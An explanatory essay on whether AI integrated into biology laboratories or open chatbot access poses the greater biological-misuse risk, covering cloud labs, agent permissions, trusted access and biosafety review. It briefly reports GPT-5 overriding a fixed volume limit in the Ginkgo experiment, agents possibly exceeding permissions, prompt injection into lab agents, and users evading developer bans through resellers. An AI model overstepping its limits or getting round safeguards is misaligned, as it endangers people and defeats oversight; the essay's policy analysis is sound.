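# AI in Biology Laboratories and Open Chatbot Access: How the Risk of Biological Misuse Differs

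## How access through a laboratory differs from access to a chatbot

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of biology to cause harm, most seriously by making or spreading a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Governments and AI developers have worried for some years that a large language model, an AI system that learns from text and answers in text, might help someone do this. At first they pictured one person typing questions into a chatbot. Biology laboratories are now connecting AI systems to their data, their design software and, in a few places, their robots. AI developers also give some vetted laboratories capabilities that they withhold from the public.

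People disagree about whether access to AI through a laboratory changes the risk of biological misuse. Some think it raises the risk, because a laboratory connects the AI system to materials and machines that a chatbot user lacks. Others think the open chatbot remains the bigger danger, because anyone can use it and nobody checks who they are. Still others think the answer depends on who is misusing the AI.

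General-purpose access means using a widely available model, through a chat window or a programming interface, without anyone checking the user's institution or purpose. Laboratory integration means connecting an AI system to a laboratory's data, software, ordering systems or instruments. A wet lab does physical experiments on biological material. Smith, Wong and colleagues name two bottlenecks in science: wet-lab work, and the thinking that plans experiments and interprets them (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a joint paper from the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and the AI developer OpenAI). A chatbot can help only with the thinking, while laboratory integration is an attempt to ease both bottlenecks.

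Dual-use research is legitimate research whose methods or results could also be used to cause harm. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, extends the idea to AI itself, saying that the capabilities that make a model promising for scientists are the same ones a malicious person might want. The content of a request is therefore often not enough to decide whether to grant it. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask the same question in the same words, which is why much of the debate is about who is asking.

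Uplift is how much better a person can complete a task with AI than with other resources. It depends on what the person could already do as well as on the model, so a mediocre model may give much more uplift to someone who could not already do the task than a very capable model gives to someone who could.

An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out several steps using external tools, rather than only answering questions. Some of these tools are biological AI tools, which are specialised models trained on biological data, for example to predict or design proteins or genomes. Until recently, scientists needed some programming skill to run a biological AI tool, but a general-purpose agent can now often run one on request.

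### Five points of comparison

Few sources compare the two kinds of access directly, and none of those used here does. The comparison in this section is based on developers' product pages, a research paper and press reports.

Access through a laboratory and access to a chatbot differ least in the information they provide. A chatbot can draw on what its model learnt in training and usually on web search, and most of the big biological databases are public. A laboratory adds its private record of unpublished results, failed attempts and working methods. Anthropic sells a research application, Claude Science, that can connect to a laboratory's electronic notebooks and internal systems, according to *Claude Science (beta)*. Some of a laboratory's knowledge has never been in a notebook. According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, which introduces a common language between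 agents and laboratory machines, much of what an operator needs to know about an instrument has been in paper manuals or in people's heads. Under the new standard, users write it down in ordinary language, where an agent can read it. If that practice spreads, the gap in information could widen, because an integrated system would hold know-how that no model could have learnt from the internet.

The gap in computing and design tools between laboratories and private users is smaller than it looks. The chipmaker NVIDIA has packaged tools for protein folding, genomic analysis, protein design and other tasks as ready-made skills for agents, and distributes them through its developer resources and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic, NVIDIA Move AI Agents Deeper into Scientific Workflows* (2026). A large laboratory will own more computing power than a private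 person, but a private person can rent it. For access to these resources, working in a laboratory matters less than running an agent, which people can do at home, instead of only typing questions into a chat window.

Laboratories have cells, chemicals and DNA, which chatbots don't supply, and accounts with firms that sell more, but they had all of these before they adopted AI. Adding an AI system changes access to materials only if the system can itself place orders or draw on stock, and none of the developers' reports discussed below describes an agent that placed its own orders.

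The biggest difference is in how experiments are physically carried out. A chatbot user must do the experiment themselves, with whatever skill they have, or pay someone else to do it. An integrated laboratory may be able to send the model's design straight to machines. The clearest example is the cloud laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) defines it as an automated wet lab that people run remotely through software, with robots carrying out the experiments and returning the data.

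Paying someone else to do the laboratory work is a serious option, though. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia's summary of Anthropic's first report on the use of Claude in drug development, the founder and only employee of Mithril Medicine used Claude to help organise work at 11 outside laboratories. He went from an idea to encouraging results in mice in under 18 months. The project was a legitimate one on rare muscular diseases, and staff at any of the 11 laboratories could have asked what the work was for. Still, it shows that a person can get a lot of laboratory work done without having a laboratory or connecting the AI system to any instrument.

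Finally, a laboratory knows more about its users than a chatbot developer does. The developer has an email address, perhaps a payment card, and the user's conversations. A laboratory hired its staff and can see what they are working on, and their colleagues may notice if something is wrong. Developers can use some of that knowledge by dealing with the institution. OpenAI, for example, offers its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, only to organisations that pass a review (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Software can also add to what a laboratory knows. In Claude Science, every output carries a record of the code and messages that produced it, although Anthropic presents the record as a way to help reproduce results, and it deters misuse only if somebody reads it.

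These five points do not always occur together, and treating them as if they did causes much confusion. Anyone with an ordinary paid Claude subscription can install Claude Science, so an unvetted person can run an agent connected to dozens of scientific databases. This combines laboratory-style integration with general-purpose access. Conversely, OpenAI's approved customers can use GPT-Rosalind inside ChatGPT, where a vetted scientist may only be chatting. An argument about "laboratory access" may therefore be about the connections or about the vetting, and the two could easily have opposite effects on risk.

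### Outsiders, insiders and the agent itself

Harm could come from three directions, and the five points bear on each differently.

An outsider is someone with no legitimate place in a laboratory. A general-purpose chatbot gives this person information and perhaps design tools, but they still have to obtain the materials and do the bench work themselves. The fair baseline for their uplift is what they could have done with a search engine, textbooks and the same amount of time. An outsider might also try to get into a laboratory's AI system with a stolen password or by posing as a genuine customer. If that worked, they would have access to everything the laboratory had connected to the system.

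An insider is a person who misuses access that an institution legitimately gave them. Insiders already have training, materials, equipment and an innocent reason to be in the building, so AI would probably add less to their knowledge than to an outsider's. It could still speed up their work, or help them in a neighbouring speciality where they would otherwise have had to ask a colleague, who might wonder why they were asking. However, work done through a connected system leaves records that work done by hand does not. Whether these effects raise or lower the overall risk is an empirical question.

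The third source of risk, the agent itself, differs from the other two because it can cause harm that nobody intends. An agent might misread an instruction, exceed its permissions while pursuing a task, or start an experiment that nobody requested. A model that only answers questions can be dangerously wrong, but a person still has to act on the answer. If the model has write access to a machine, that human step may disappear. This source therefore poses almost no risk of physical harm without integration, and the risk grows with every instrument that a laboratory connects.

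### Systems that read and compute

How much this matters in practice depends on what laboratories have connected to AI systems. Five projects from 2026 fairly represent the range. In most of them, the AI system reads data, runs software and makes proposals, while people do all the physical work with samples.

The Life Sciences plugin for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and running code, is the simplest. OpenAI released the plugin in April 2026 to give Codex access to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. It handles routine jobs such as looking up a protein structure, searching for a sequence or finding a public dataset. All users can use it with OpenAI's standard models, and eligible organisations can combine it with GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI, the only source for this description, mentions no link to instruments or suppliers, so the user chooses the question, judges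 the answer and does any bench work that follows. The databases were already public, but the plugin saves users from having to learn 50 interfaces, which helps newcomers more than specialists.

Claude Science works more directly with a laboratory's own data and computers. It came out in beta at the end of June 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that can query more than 60 scientific databases, start specialist agents, and send their results to a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations. Through NVIDIA's toolkit, it can run biological AI tools, including Evo 2, a model of genomes, and OpenFold3, which predicts molecular structures. It runs on the laboratory's own computers, so large or sensitive datasets stay where they are and only the context for each step goes to Claude. It can spread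 a calculation over hundreds of processors. It needs the user's approval before using new computing resources, and the user can review or revoke that decision. In organisations, an administrator has to switch the application on, but this step doesn't apply to individual subscribers, who have no administrator.

Anthropic's examples of early users give some idea of which decisions people still make. Manifold Bio, which designs medicines that home in on particular tissues, used the application to nominate the biological targets for its latest round of experiments. Claude ranked the candidates by criteria that Manifold had learnt from its own private data. People ran the experiments, but the agent heavily influenced which ones they ran. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that analyses of inherited cancer risk took about a tenth as long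 as before, and his group validated the results independently. Because Anthropic picked these customers, their results show what is possible at best and are little evidence of what ordinary users achieve.

In coverage of the launch, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's sales to healthcare and life-science customers, as saying that Claude can "run the work" where six months earlier it could only help. Taken literally, this would mean bench experiments, but the product does not do those, and Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* calls it a workbench for every digital step of life science. Buntz also points out that the application runs on Anthropic's existing models. Subscribers could already talk to these models, so whatever the application adds to their abilities comes from its connections.

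Anthropic's wet lab is a much bigger step into the physical world for the company than for its AI. TechCrunch reported on 18 September 2026 that Anthropic had confirmed it has a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. The fullest account of the lab's purpose is a Reuters interview with Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, in The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*. He compared the arrangement to that of most biotechnology companies, which do some work in their own facilities and some at outside partners.

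The main source on the laboratory's safety conditions is a 23 September post by Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Anthropic says that the laboratory works only at the two lowest of the four standard biosafety levels, that it handles no pathogens that can infect humans, and that human scientists perform all the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny adds that the post describes no outside oversight of the laboratory.

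Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the laboratory's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of one class of enzyme. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. Anthropic says this work can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. The result's scientific value is disputed, since no journal has reviewed it and a University of Copenhagen researcher says his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. The dispute matters little to the question of access. The agents could reach sequence data and software, while people set the direction and did the physical work. One of the unnamed sources for the Reuters report said that Anthropic wants Claude to direct robots with limited human intervention,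 but that is an ambition and not part of the practice the company has described so far.

Work on protein design has been divided in the same way. Anthropic had Claude design small proteins that bind to chosen targets (*Claude accelerates protein design*). According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio*, Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the findings are self-reported, and that Anthropic regards the capability as dual-use and blocks protein design on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. So the tools for a task may be free to download even when the best model for running them is blocked from helping.

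Press accounts can make such a project sound more automated than it was. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports that the company BigHat Biosciences "combined Claude with automated laboratory equipment" to improve two antibody fragments, testing about 1,010 variants in ten weeks. The version in Inc. Russia is more specific. BigHat connected Claude to its laboratory data system, Claude proposed changes to the molecules, and the laboratory made and tested them. The results then informed Claude's next proposals. In this account, Claude was linked to the laboratory through data rather than through control of the equipment.

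### Systems that act

The OpenAI and Ginkgo project went a step beyond this, and it is the best documented case because the two companies published a long technical paper. It aimed to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This common method produces proteins in a prepared mixture, without growing living cells. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model when it was released in August 2025, proposed a batch of mixtures. Software checked each design and turned it into instructions for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, where robots combined the ingredients, incubated them and measured the output. GPT-5 then analysed the measurements and designed the next batch. Smith and colleagues ran six such rounds over six months and reduced the cost of a standard test protein to $422 per gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier report, which is the 40 percent reduction cited in headlines. The yield per litre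 also rose by 27 percent.

OpenAI's other headline number is that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over the six rounds. The technical paper gives those figures for the whole project. For the six rounds that GPT-5 designed, it gives 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures, though its round-by-round counts add up to 28,008. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion. But an "experiment" here is one recipe in a few tiny wells of a plastic plate that holds 77 others, so the total is not comparable to 36,000 experiments in the everyday sense.

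It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved two of the main ingredients. For the fourth, they also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, fuller experimental data and the paper that held the previous record. Performance then jumped, which Smith and colleagues attribute to the combination of changes. They compared the result with the published record, not with the same staff working without GPT-5, so the 40 percent figure is not an estimate of uplift. The figure also comes from tests on a single protein. When they tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced six of them in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

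People kept most of the decisions that would matter for safety. They chose the goal, wrote every robot protocol after deciding not to let GPT-5 do so, and fixed the plate layout, controls and permitted volumes in advance. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, and staff bought those that were commercially available. Staff also prepared the supplies and loaded and unloaded the machines. Within those limits, though, the model's designs went to the robots, and software checked that the designs made scientific sense and that the machines could execute them. The paper does not describe this software as screening for misuse.

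The check sometimes failed even at its own purpose, as two of the 480 plates turned out to be flawed after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, which took the total over the permitted limit, and staff tightened the rule afterwards. The error only wasted a plate, but it shows on a small scale how a software limit can fail. Smith and colleagues deserve credit for reporting it. Both companies had an interest in a good result. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, an outside account, calls the results measurable and the limitations significant. OpenAI acknowledges that the work may have implications for biosecurity, which it says it assesses under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

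The agents planned for Janelia, the research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), are meant to work more closely with laboratory instruments. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it and HHMI, a large American research charity, would develop agents for use inside laboratories. These would connect a broad store of experimental knowledge to scientific instruments and analysis software. Anthropic promised that Claude would augment scientific judgment and not replace it, but did not specify which decisions scientists would keep. A parallel partnership with the Allen Institute, known for its maps of the mouse brain, had the simpler aim of developing agents to integrate data, manage knowledge and help design experiments.

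By late August the Janelia collaboration had led to the Model Hardware Standard, the common language for machines mentioned earlier. The standard reduces each device to simple commands. Some read from the device (get the temperature), and others write to it, which makes it act (set the temperature). An agent that can do both can run a microscope, a liquid-handling robot or a robotic arm. It can also chain commands into a program that the devices then execute without the model reasoning at each step. This is faster, but someone who supervises the agent by following its reasoning will have nothing to follow for part of the time.

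Anthropic reports that a scientist at Janelia used the standard to run a microscopy rig from one system, where it had previously needed seven vendors' programs. In the pilot that went furthest, at Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, and finished a routine series of measurements about three times faster than before. TecnoAndroid, citing the published documentation, adds that the agent judged its first result inadequate, adjusted the plan and ran a second experiment without human intervention. The software therefore decided whether and how to repeat the work, a decision normally made by a scientist.

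Anthropic says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight, and gives the example of researchers at the drug company Genentech who had to explain to Claude that foam in a sample was a physical problem, not a software bug. Anthropic is also still developing safeguards against misuse of AI-controlled equipment. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) reports that only a limited number of partners have the standard for now. But Anthropic intends to make it open source, and it works with any developer's model. Once it is public, people will be able to connect other models to laboratory robots without Anthropic's approval, and Claude's refusals will not apply to those models.

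AI control of laboratory instruments remains the exception, judging by the cases above and a few indirect signs. None of these sources gives a count of laboratories that let an agent control their instruments. According to Inc. Russia, in most of the examples in Anthropic's drug-development report, the model proposes molecules and the companies test them. A Deloitte survey cited by Anthropic found that only 14 percent of leaders in drug and medical-device companies reported full implementation of AI tools in daily work, and that figure covers AI tools of every kind, most of which don't involve robots. Kauderer-Abrams, whose company has a strong incentive to promote the technology, told Reuters that automating the execution of laboratory work was in its "very early innings".

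## The case that laboratory adoption raises the risk

The case that laboratory adoption raises the risk is partly a forecast, because few laboratories let an AI agent control their instruments yet. It assumes that risk depends on how many of the things an attacker needs are within reach at once. No single work makes the whole case, so this section combines arguments from several.

### The concentration of resources

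A chatbot user who wants to do harm still needs materials, equipment and practical skills, all of which are available in a working laboratory. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue that the risk from an AI system depends on its users' expertise, intent and access to laboratories as well as on what the system can do. They rate AI protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but a higher one if the user can also get DNA made, is an insider, or has a system that runs experiments autonomously. They call these ratings a heuristic, and nobody has validated them, but the same advice is more useful to someone who can act on it right away.

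The laboratory had its materials before it had AI, so integration adds planning that is directly connected to the means of carrying out the plan. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that one system can now search the literature, generate designs, plan and troubleshoot experiments, select materials and control the automation. In an ordinary laboratory, several people often share these jobs, and any of them might raise a concern. Models can already control some laboratory equipment. Chan and colleagues describe three validation experiments in which scripts written by an OpenAI model successfully directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA. They rate autonomous laboratory work as high-risk because the danger grows with the system's autonomy, even if no single output is especially sophisticated.

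Laboratory users may also face weaker safeguards in the model itself. Developers protect their public models with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect risky requests or outputs and block them or send them to a weaker model. Classifiers can also hinder legitimate research, so some developers offer trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users capabilities or permissions withheld from the public. If a developer approves someone who intends harm, or an approved user later decides to cause it, the model may help with something that the public version would have refused.

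Harmful work is also easier to hide in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues note that weapons development and legitimate research often need the same materials and technology. Someone who has laboratory supplies delivered to a flat may attract attention, but a biology department that orders the same supplies every week will not. Similarly, a worrying question to the AI system may look like a routine question about the department's subject.

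If all this is connected, a single stolen account or hijacked agent could reach much of it. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety controls in automated laboratories, warns that intruders could gain access to an AI-directed cloud laboratory or inject commands into it. The agent might also follow malicious instructions planted in material it reads. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes an intruder who takes over a laboratory's control software and subtly changes temperatures or concentrations, which could ruin years of research. Making a weapon remotely would be much harder than this kind of sabotage, because the intruder would need the laboratory to have the right materials in stock and would then have to get the product out of the building.

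A laboratory's private data is a less obvious part of the concentration. Steph Guerra of RAND, a research organisation, told Axios for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that much of the data and many of the tools that drug and biotechnology companies produce are proprietary, so access to them is already restricted. She worries more about open data and tools. Her view seems right for now, and it somewhat weakens the case that laboratory adoption raises the risk. But once a company connects its private data to an agent, the restriction can be no stronger than the controls on that agent.

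### What agents and biological tools do together

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, argued in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) that AI agents and biological AI tools may create risks when combined that neither presents to the same degree alone. Biological AI tools are often hard to use because the user has to choose the right tool, prepare the inputs, perhaps write some code, and interpret a technical output. An agent may be able to do most of this work even if it is worse than the tool at the biology. A developer who tests the two separately could therefore miss what they can do together.

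The Forum divides the added risk into two categories. The first, lowering barriers to entry, means letting more people use biological capabilities that already exist. The agent only has to reduce the expertise required, for example by explaining a tool or running several in sequence. The second, raising the ceiling of harm, means letting even highly skilled people do things that were previously impractical or impossible, by improving designs, speeding up optimisation or coordinating complicated engineering.

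For experts, the ceiling on what anyone in their field can do matters more than the barriers to entry. A trained virologist got past most of those barriers years ago, so lowering them saves some time but changes little else. Novices gain little from a higher ceiling, because a brilliant design is useless to someone who cannot make it. Laboratories employ experts, so if integration creates a serious new danger there, it will probably do so by raising the ceiling. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that AI may improve the abilities of states and groups with comparable resources by a smaller proportion than a novice's, but that even a modest improvement could have larger consequences when they can combine it with specialist staff, private data and automation.

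A laboratory can also test whether a model's designs work, give the model the results and ask for better designs, as Ginkgo and OpenAI did with their protein mixtures. Someone at home with an agent and a design tool gets only a list of untested candidates.

The evidence for lower barriers is better than the evidence for a higher ceiling, which matters most for laboratories but is more speculative. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that agents can already manage initial interactions with biological tools, which could reduce the expertise that users need. It recommended separate tests of whether agents can design anything. Chan and colleagues say that no published study has yet shown AI designing a novel human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments to confirm the result. The Forum calls its own brief preliminary,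 and when it discusses the ceiling, it mostly describes what AI systems "could" or "may" do.

The Forum's argument is a good reason to think that integration adds risk wherever it happens, but the Forum was not comparing laboratories with chatbots, either. The same combination is available on a home computer, and the brief mentions cloud laboratories only in passing, as something that could further reduce the remaining barriers. A claim about laboratories in particular also has to take into account their materials and machines.

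### Whether the AI system can use what the laboratory has

Laboratories often have resources that their AI systems cannot use, but the concentration argument assumes otherwise. For example, an agent that can read the freezer inventory but cannot make a robot open the freezer has gained some information but no materials.

A chemistry experiment at the University of Toronto shows how narrow an agent's permissions can be. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose which chemical samples to measure and interpret the results, but gave it no way to command the instrument directly. A researcher first approved the campaign's goal, its method, the number of measurements and the samples the agent could use. Separate software then checked every request. In the first 52 minutes it refused 12, including one made before the researcher had switched on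 the agent's permission to act. Keeping these checks outside the model matters because a model may misinterpret or misapply limits written into its instructions, which is why *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent as a fallible operator.

Some systems require a person's consent before each action. The laboratory agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) can look things up freely but needs the user's explicit approval for any operation that changes something. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes a similar system that shows a consent dialog before each operation unless it is in read-only mode. Close supervision seems to be common at present. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, cites a study in which most agents in working use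 took only a handful of steps before a person intervened. It also says that most self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and machines carry them out, still operate at low levels of autonomy.

The inference fails where permissions are narrow or a person must approve each physical step. But the Toronto experiment shows how such limits can loosen. The researcher approved the whole campaign once, and the agent later worked for nearly eight and a half hours without a message from anyone, submitting 13 samples. About 20 minutes after giving that approval, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The software could not amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign's record without passing through the approval process. This was harmless, and Liu and colleagues report it as a limitation of their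 design, but it shows that even a reasonable request can lead to approval being bypassed when the software has no way to handle it.

If an agent asks for approval at every step, people get tired of giving it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns of this approval fatigue and of users who grant agents more access than the agents need. Scientists also have good reasons to want fewer interruptions. In an interview with the trade magazine GEN, a researcher named Cong compared laboratory agents to self-driving cars, which he said have a 68 percent lower crash rate per mile than human drivers. He argued that people should choose the destination, but "we do not need humans to always execute the driving." This may be a good argument about accidents, but it doesn't address users who deliberately give an agent a harmful goal.

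In all three systems with approvals described above, the researcher using the agent also approves its actions. This works well against an agent's mistakes, but it does nothing to stop a researcher who intends harm, since they can approve their own requests, and little to stop a thief with that researcher's password. To guard against these people, a laboratory would need approval from a second person, or limits that the user cannot change.

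### Whether the rules have kept up

Stephen Turner, whom Semafor describes as a leading scientist, argues that AI can now design and run biological experiments and that regulation has not kept up. According to Semafor's summary of his article, which The Conversation had published by mid-April 2026, AI also makes biological engineering accessible to more people, and research suggests that users can get around the safeguards on dangerous capabilities.

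Semafor's example is the Ginkgo project, where it says GPT-5 "autonomously operated" the experiments. That overstates the model's independence, but the argument about governance depends only on the speed of the work, which was too fast for anyone to have reviewed tens of thousands of mixtures one at a time.

Others agree that policy lags behind the technology. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center calls American governance of AI and biology fragmented and slow, with mostly voluntary safeguards on the most advanced models. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* says more specifically that existing policy does not address the combination of capable models and remotely accessible laboratories. The Belfer Center's criticism applies as much to public chatbots as to laboratories, so it does not show that laboratories are governed less well than chatbots.

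An obvious reply to Turner is that laboratories, unlike people at home with a chatbot, already have biosafety review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed a new version of this review in August 2026. Under the draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), an investigator who wants to work with hazardous biological material must usually submit a protocol to a committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. The committee assesses the risks, the facilities and the staff's training, and can approve the work for up to three years. The investigator must return for approval before making any change that could affect the safety assessment. An experiment on a dangerous virus needs the same permission whether an AI system or a student suggested it.

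The reply is that NIH designed this review for projects that people propose and run. It relies on an investigator to notice when a change matters and report it, but an AI agent may redesign an experiment after every round, including overnight. The draft mentions AI in its definition of a novel organism. It also lists responsibilities for institutions, committees, safety officers, investigators and NIH itself, but none of them deals with software that plans or runs experiments.

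This problem looks fixable. A committee could approve a range of permitted work in advance, much as the Toronto researcher did, and require a new review before the agent goes outside it. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls for containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions under which experiments should stop for review.

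The reply is weaker on deliberate misuse, because biosafety review is mostly about accidents. NIH describes risk assessment as a way to identify the likelihood and severity of accidental exposure or release. Committees can also require security measures, but they judge the protocol they are given, and a person planning an attack would not submit an honest one. This was also true before AI. GovAI argues that good biosafety practice would expose some unauthorised work, but calls it a foundation for targeted biosecurity measures, not a substitute for them.

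NIH's draft would also bind only institutions that receive NIH money, though it would encourage others to follow it. Separate American regulations apply to everyone who works with select agents, a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Neither would cover privately funded companies working with unlisted materials, and some of these companies may be among the quickest to connect AI agents to robots. GovAI's proposal would reach some of them through AI developers. It would make biosafety certification a condition of managed access, under which only validated users may use a tool or dataset, and riskier tools and datasets require stricter checks. A company that takes no public money would then have to show that its laboratory was safe before using the riskiest biological models.

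## The case that general-purpose access is the greater risk

A safety committee can inspect a laboratory, and a developer can refuse to deal with one that lacks the certificate GovAI proposes. Neither measure applies to a person using a chatbot at home. People who think general-purpose access is the greater risk believe this gap in oversight matters more than anything a laboratory might connect to its AI system. A public chatbot has far more users than any laboratory has staff, its developer knows little about most of them, and a beginner can learn more from it than a trained scientist can.

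### The number of people with access

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra says she is concerned that more people will reach the level of expertise needed to create a pandemic virus. Her concern has some historical support. Seth Donoughe, a research scientist at the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, says in Chow's 2025 TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that lack of expertise was one of the major reasons past attempts to make biological weapons failed. If he is right, the difficulty of biology has been an unplanned safeguard, and a good enough chatbot would weaken it everywhere at once.

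Very few people attempt a biological attack. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) counts a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, all fairly small. When attackers are this rare, the size of the group with access matters a great deal. A rough way to compare the risk from two groups is to multiply three numbers for each: how many people have access, what share of them would attempt an attack, and how much AI adds to an attempt's chance of success. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users, that 100,000 scientists have access through laboratories, and that one person in ten million in either group would attempt an attack. (These numbers and those in the next paragraph are invented.) The chatbot's users would include ten would-be attackers on average, and there would be about a one in a hundred chance that the scientists included even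 one.

The argument could fail on the third number. Suppose AI raises a scientist's chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent, and an ordinary user's from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The ordinary user's chance rises tenfold and the scientist's only doubles, but the scientist's absolute gain is about 110 times as large. Ordinary users still account for about nine times as much added risk, because there are a thousand times as many of them. If their chances were ten times smaller both before and after, the two groups would add about the same risk. The argument therefore requires AI to give ordinary users some real prospect of success, not just a larger relative gain.

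Nobody knows how likely that is, and it may be impossible to measure directly. As Guerra put it, "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon" (*One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, September 2026).

### What developers know about their users

A laboratory has known staff, a safety committee and records of its work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that drug company staff handle dangerous biological material all the time under their own protocols, and that "we can piggyback on those protocols," according to The Irish Times. Those protocols cover physical material and were not written to catch worrying conversations with an AI system, but they give the AI developer an institution to hold responsible and someone to contact.

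When someone misuses a public chatbot, the developer can usually only close their account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. All of these users had got around the company's ban on users in certain countries, some through unauthorised resellers. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts linked to one of these resellers, but the operator was back within days. A scientist dismissed from a laboratory for misconduct would find it much harder to start again elsewhere.

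These cases support the part of the argument that says unvetted access is hard to police, even for a company that is trying. They support the rest less well, because the people involved were working scientists, not novices, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The company chose the cases because they were notable, so they cannot show who usually misuses Claude, but they do show that some users of the public service are experts. An expert with a laboratory who uses a public chatbot may combine an insider's bench skills with an outsider's anonymity, so counting only novices would understate the risk from general-purpose access.

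### The argument for gating

If the danger comes mainly from people whom nobody has checked, a natural remedy is to reserve the most dangerous capabilities for scientists who need them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, was early to make this argument, telling Chow in 2025 that developers should give their unfiltered models only to trusted third parties. A researcher in a university biology department should be able to ask about dangerous viruses, he said, but not "random people who made an account a second ago."

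A study by SecureBio and other organisations tested AI models on practical problems in virology. The questions described an experiment that had gone wrong and asked for the most likely cause, which takes knowledge that scientists learn from colleagues and can't easily look up. Virologists with doctorates scored an average of 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. Models have improved since then. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, and they beat every expert human score on its written tests. Their results were strong but less conclusive on tests that required them to carry out tasks.

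Hendrycks said it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since moved in his direction, and all three now run trusted access programmes. The Irish Times reports that Fable, Anthropic's leading model, redirects most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so their safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. It can no longer rule out that its newest models could help such users, so it now restricts a much wider range of dual-use questions on its public service.

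Direct comparisons of the two kinds of access are unusual, but some people who test safeguards make them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) argues that an open consumer assistant should not have to meet the same standard as a controlled platform for verified life scientists. The 16 combinations of models and agent software it tested missed many disguised threats and refused a significant share of routine research. If a model can't reliably tell threats from routine research, knowing who is asking becomes more useful. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* scores models partly on prompts that they should refuse from the general public but permit from verified researchers.

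Whether restricting a capability to vetted laboratories lowers the total risk depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If it would have given the capability to everyone, the restriction removes most of the potential attackers and adds none. If it would have blocked the capability for everyone, giving laboratories access adds some risk, however careful the vetting. Both descriptions can fit the same programme. A biologist who gets permission to ask Fable questions that the public version won't answer has more access than before, but the public might have had that access too if Anthropic had been unable to offer it selectively.

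Gating also has drawbacks, which its supporters tend to treat as small. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Chow that AI could help scientists work on local diseases in countries that lack specialist skills. Those scientists might be among the hardest for an American company to verify. If they cannot get approval, gating will hurt them most, and they are among the people with the fewest alternatives.

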